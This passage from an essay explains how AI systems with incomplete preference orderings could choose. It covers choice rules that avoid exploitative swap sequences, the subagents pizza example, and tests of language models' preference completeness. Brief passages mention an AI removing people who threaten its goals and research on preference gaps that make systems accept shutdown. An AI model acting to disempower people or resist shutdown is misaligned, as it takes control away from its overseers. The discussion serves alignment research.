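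His other proposal gives the system a probability, for each pair of outcomes, that one is better than the other. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition must have a 25% or greater chance of failing. For a cycle with n conditions, that minimum is 1/n. These probabilities make it easier to act because the system can choose the option most likely to be best, either always or only when its lead over the next option is large enough. However, the system needs numerical values for these probabilities, which a partial ordering doesn't require.

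Eckersley thinks the main difficulty with partial orderings is choosing between unranked options. The system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, do research, or treat the options as equally good. He does not think any of these is ideal. Doing nothing is itself an option, and it may be worse than all the others. Treating unranked options as equally good runs into the small-improvement problem.

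He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower people unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. An agent that is certain of one goal has a motive to remove anyone who might get in its way. However, a partial ordering does not obviously eliminate that motive. Money and control over events help with almost any goal, so every admissible value function may rank acquiring them above not acquiring them. The intersection ordering would then rank them the same way.

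In 2023 Elliott Thornley, whose objections to critical ranges are described above, proposed gaps in an AI system's ranking for a different purpose, as part of a way to build systems that let people shut them down. In the debate about his proposal, researchers suggested several rules for how an agent with unranked options could act, a question Eckersley had left open.

### Many undominated policies, few that are best on some weighting

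In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Multi-objective versions give a separate reward for each good, so each policy has an expected total for each good. To compare actions, the system can add the immediate rewards from each action to the totals it could still achieve afterwards, keeping each good separate. It then discards only the combinations of totals that another combination dominates, so nobody has to choose weights for the goods before training.

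The list of undominated policies can become very long. Suppose a system makes ten decisions. In the first it can produce either 1 unit of welfare or 1.05 units of freedom, and in the second either 2 units of welfare or 2.05 of freedom. The welfare on offer keeps doubling, up to 512 units in the tenth decision, and the freedom on offer is always 0.05 units more. This gives 1,024 policies, none of which dominates another, because a policy with more total welfare always has less total freedom.

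Only 11 of these policies are best on some weighted sum. When the weight on welfare is below a half, the best policy picks freedom every time. As the weight rises from 0.50 to about 0.51, the best policy switches to welfare one decision at a time, starting with the largest. The other 1,013 policies are undominated but not best on any weighting, so Levi's rule excludes them.

A designer who keeps only the 11 policies gives up little if the system will act many times, because for each discarded policy, some random mixture of the 11 does better, on average, on both goods. This reasoning is weaker when the system decides only once, as it was for the Romans' mixed plan of houses and temples.

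Someone still has to choose from the list. In *Cone Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Hamel and Kostner note that even a slight change in the weights can change the ranking, and suggest that a panel agree on a range for each weight instead of an exact value. In their example, a student's average mark counts for between 70% and 80%, and credits earned make up the rest. For each weighting within the agreed ranges, they count how many options a given option matches or beats, including itself. The option's score is its lowest count.

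This score can give first place to an undominated option that no weighted sum would put first. It also depends on which bad options are on the list. In one of their examples, adding five options that are worse than one candidate but not comparable to another raises the first candidate's score from 1 to 6, while the other's stays at 2. A designer could therefore change the winner by adding options that nobody would choose. People can avoid this by choosing from the list directly, but then they have to make the trade-off that the system left open.

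### Swapping A+ for B, and B for A

If the system chooses for itself, it may make the swaps described at the start, from A+ to B and then from B to A, and end up worse off. It may also miss a gain by refusing to swap A for B when it could then have swapped B for A+.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a choice rule he calls strong maximality. It removes every option ranked below another, then every option ranked level with one already removed, and so on. His example is a teacher who ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but cannot rank Ann against Carol. A rule that permits every maximal option, meaning any option with no other ranked above it, would let her choose Ann or Carol. Strong maximality removes Bob because Ann is better, and then Carol because she is level with Bob.

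But the teacher's ranking is not transitive. Bradley proves that his rule, strong maximality, permits exactly the maximal options when a ranking is transitive. The intersection ordering is always transitive, so strong maximality does not prevent the swaps if the system applies it to one swap at a time.

Thornley responds in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023). He suggests that an agent should remember the options it has turned down and never settle for one that is worse than any of them. After swapping A+ for B, it must refuse to swap B for A. The rule prevents the loss without adding a general preference for B over A, since an agent that started with B could still accept A. But two agents with the same ranking and the same options may have to choose differently because of their histories.

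Memory alone does not prevent missed gains, because an agent that keeps A has not yet turned down A+. Thornley therefore proposes a broader rule that rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a better result. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, similarly applies strong maximality to whole plans. At the start, the agent rejects the plan that ends with A because keeping A+ is better. Once the agent holds B, only B and A are left, and neither is better than the other. Petersen therefore also excludes a plan if a better alternative was available earlier.

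| Rule | Holds A+; can swap for B, then A | Holds A; can swap for B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each swap separately | may end with A | may end with A |
| Refuse anything worse than an option turned down | ends with A+ or B | may end with A |
| Choose between whole plans, as Petersen proposes | ends with A+ or B | ends with B or A+ |

Petersen proves that agents that follow his rule never choose a plan when a better one is available, even under uncertainty. But an agent can plan only for swaps it has thought of. Suppose it gives up A+ for B without realising that anyone might later offer A. To avoid a loss, it must then refuse A, although it ranks neither A nor B above the other. To an observer, it looks as if the agent prefers B to A.

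Petersen shows that surprises of this kind, however many there are, cannot fill all the gaps if the options fall into separate groups, with every pair ranked inside a group and no pair ranked across groups. The best options in different groups then always remain open to the agent. Many partial orderings lack this structure. The three futures in the first example do not form such groups, because C ranks below both A and B, but A and B are unranked against each other. Petersen also shows, assuming only transitivity, that the agent can always choose freely between A and B if no possible option is better than either.

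Wentworth objects that choosing a whole plan merely fills the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start, because the agent then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that following one permitted plan does not make the other plans wrong. Wentworth's description works well for predicting what a particular system will do after it has chosen a plan. But it leaves out what would happen if we ran the system again, since it might choose a different plan, though never one that leads from A+ to A.

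### Would the parts of such an agent agree to fill its gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to remove them. They imagine a system with two parts that share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. This veto rule is the intersection ordering with two value functions.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
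| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could move from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Who gains from such a deal depends on which offers they get. Suppose they will have 100 pizzas, half with mushroom and half with anchovy. They will be offered anchovy in exchange for ten of the mushroom pizzas, and pepperoni in exchange for all 50 anchovy pizzas. No pizza gets a second offer. If both give up their vetoes, David loses far more anchovy than he gains. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to draw a random number when the two sign the agreement. In this case, John gives up his veto for certain, and David has a one-in-five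 chance of giving up his.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Both give them up | 40 | 10 | 50 | 170 | 240 |
| Random agreement, on average | 40 | 50 | 10 | 210 | 160 |

The random agreement keeps the expected amount of anchovy the same and replaces ten mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, so both gain. If the draw requires David to give up his veto, the ranking is complete. Otherwise anchovy and pepperoni are the only unranked pair, and a single function can represent them as tied. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like these in their preferences will tend to commit themselves to complete preferences.

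In this example, the agreement amounts to choosing an exchange rate, because it scores highest of all the arrangements of vetoes on a weighted sum that gives David two thirds of the weight. More generally, if an agent can randomise between a finite number of policies and judges them by expected scores, every undominated policy is best on some weighted sum. An agent that picks one will therefore act as though it had settled the weights. But its ranking does not determine which undominated policy to pick, and an agreement that favoured John would have been best under a different weighting.

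The argument also depends on the parts judging the agreement by overall chances, as Francis and Gustafsson do in the puzzle of the two boxes. No single swap produces a pizza that both parts prefer, because each swap goes either from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni.

Thornley's main objection is that the agent in this argument looks ahead when it signs the agreement but not when it trades. If it looked ahead while trading, it could get much of the gain without an agreement. An agent that never looks ahead would not notice what it was missing, so it would have no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell reply that someone else, such as a designer, might do the planning, or that a training process might have the same effect. That is a real possibility for AI systems, but an agent's own interest in avoiding losses doesn't establish what designers or training would produce.

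Wentworth adds that an agent may look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answers that the agent can treat the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and an offer of anchovy, with probability r that it can later swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If it plans to accept both offers, David's expected score is 3 − r, which is always above the 1 he gets from mushroom. John's is 1 + 2r, which is at least the 2 he gets from mushroom when r is at least 1/2. In that case trading is better than keeping the mushroom pizza, so an agent that chooses between plans will trade. When r is below 1/2, the two plans are unranked, and the agent may keep the mushroom pizza.

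An agreement still helps when the gains come from many separate pizzas, as in the table. But an agent that compares policies for all 100 pizzas at once would reject keeping both vetoes even without an agreement, because that policy scores 200 and 150 while the alternative scores 210 and 160.

Other conditions can fail too. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no single set of probabilities that suits both, although they might be able to bet on their disagreement. The burden of making an agreement can also outweigh its benefits. One commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that two traders who each know only their own valuation cannot always complete trades that would benefit both. This limit matters more for a market or a committee than for an AI system whose designer can inspect both value functions.

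Irreversible choices are a more serious limit when the stakes are long-term. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, the agent's parts gain nothing by agreeing to accept that trade. Wentworth accepts that the agent would then be indifferent between filling the gap in its preferences and leaving it. A society that gives up freedom for welfare may likewise never get the chance to trade some of that welfare for something better.

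### Evidence from language models

Nobody deliberately gives today's language models a partial ordering, but researchers have tested whether the models' stated preferences are complete. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question offered two outcomes and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

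Larger models chose more consistently, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing completeness. Cycles among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. This is good evidence that their rankings are close to transitive. But consistent choice is only an indirect measure of completeness, because the format gives a model no way to report that two outcomes are unranked.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes choose the same letter even when the options are swapped. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the car over $1,000, but chose $10,000 over the car. The researchers interpreted the repeated "A" as indifference, and found that a single utility function predicted the models' other choices better if such answers were counted as an even split.

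These three amounts do not distinguish options that are equally good from options that are unranked. If $3,000 and the car were equally good, $3,100 should be better than the car. If they are unranked, the model might keep answering "A" at $2,500, $3,000 and $4,000, while always choosing the larger of two sums of money. Eckersley similarly argued that people who train AI systems treat a person's "I can't decide" as a near tie or as no information, although it may mean that the person is torn.

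Buchanan and Foster (2026) use "completeness" in a different sense in a later test, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, and counted a model as complete if it answered with one of the labels on offer, so a model that picked labels at random would get a perfect score. They also found that the models' choices were transitive or nearly so, but that adding a third investment worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model favoured one of those two.

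Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus random noise can explain a model's choices. They gave seven open models 50 items in each of four tasks and asked about every pair, using four wordings and presenting the items in both orders. If the answers came from one noisy ranking, a model that picked x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated this rule by more than chance would explain. Picking x over z 60% of the time would violate the rule without creating a cycle, because the model would still pick x more often than z, so the result is compatible with the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found.

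In one task, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which person a runaway car should sacrifice. It tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight.

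| Model | Moral dilemmas | Which city has more people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |

For comparison, human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.57. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models contain several perspectives, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". Cities have only one correct order by population, so several rankings in the last column probably reflect incomplete knowledge, and the same may be true of some of the moral answers. The method is also less reliable near the top of the table, since it recovered up to four rankings well from artificial data but did worse with five.

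Models also seem poor at recognising gaps in someone else's ranking. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers described an agent's preferences to models and asked about pairs the description left open. The models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", even when the preferences were described in ordinary language. A model's confident choice between two futures is therefore weak evidence that it ranks them.

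A better test of completeness would let the system answer "neither is better, and they are not equal", and would check whether it still gives that answer after one option is slightly improved. The test would also need to include sequences of choices, because a system that used a different ranking each time could swap pepperoni for anchovy on David's ranking, then anchovy for mushroom on John's, and end up with a pizza that is worse than pepperoni on both rankings.
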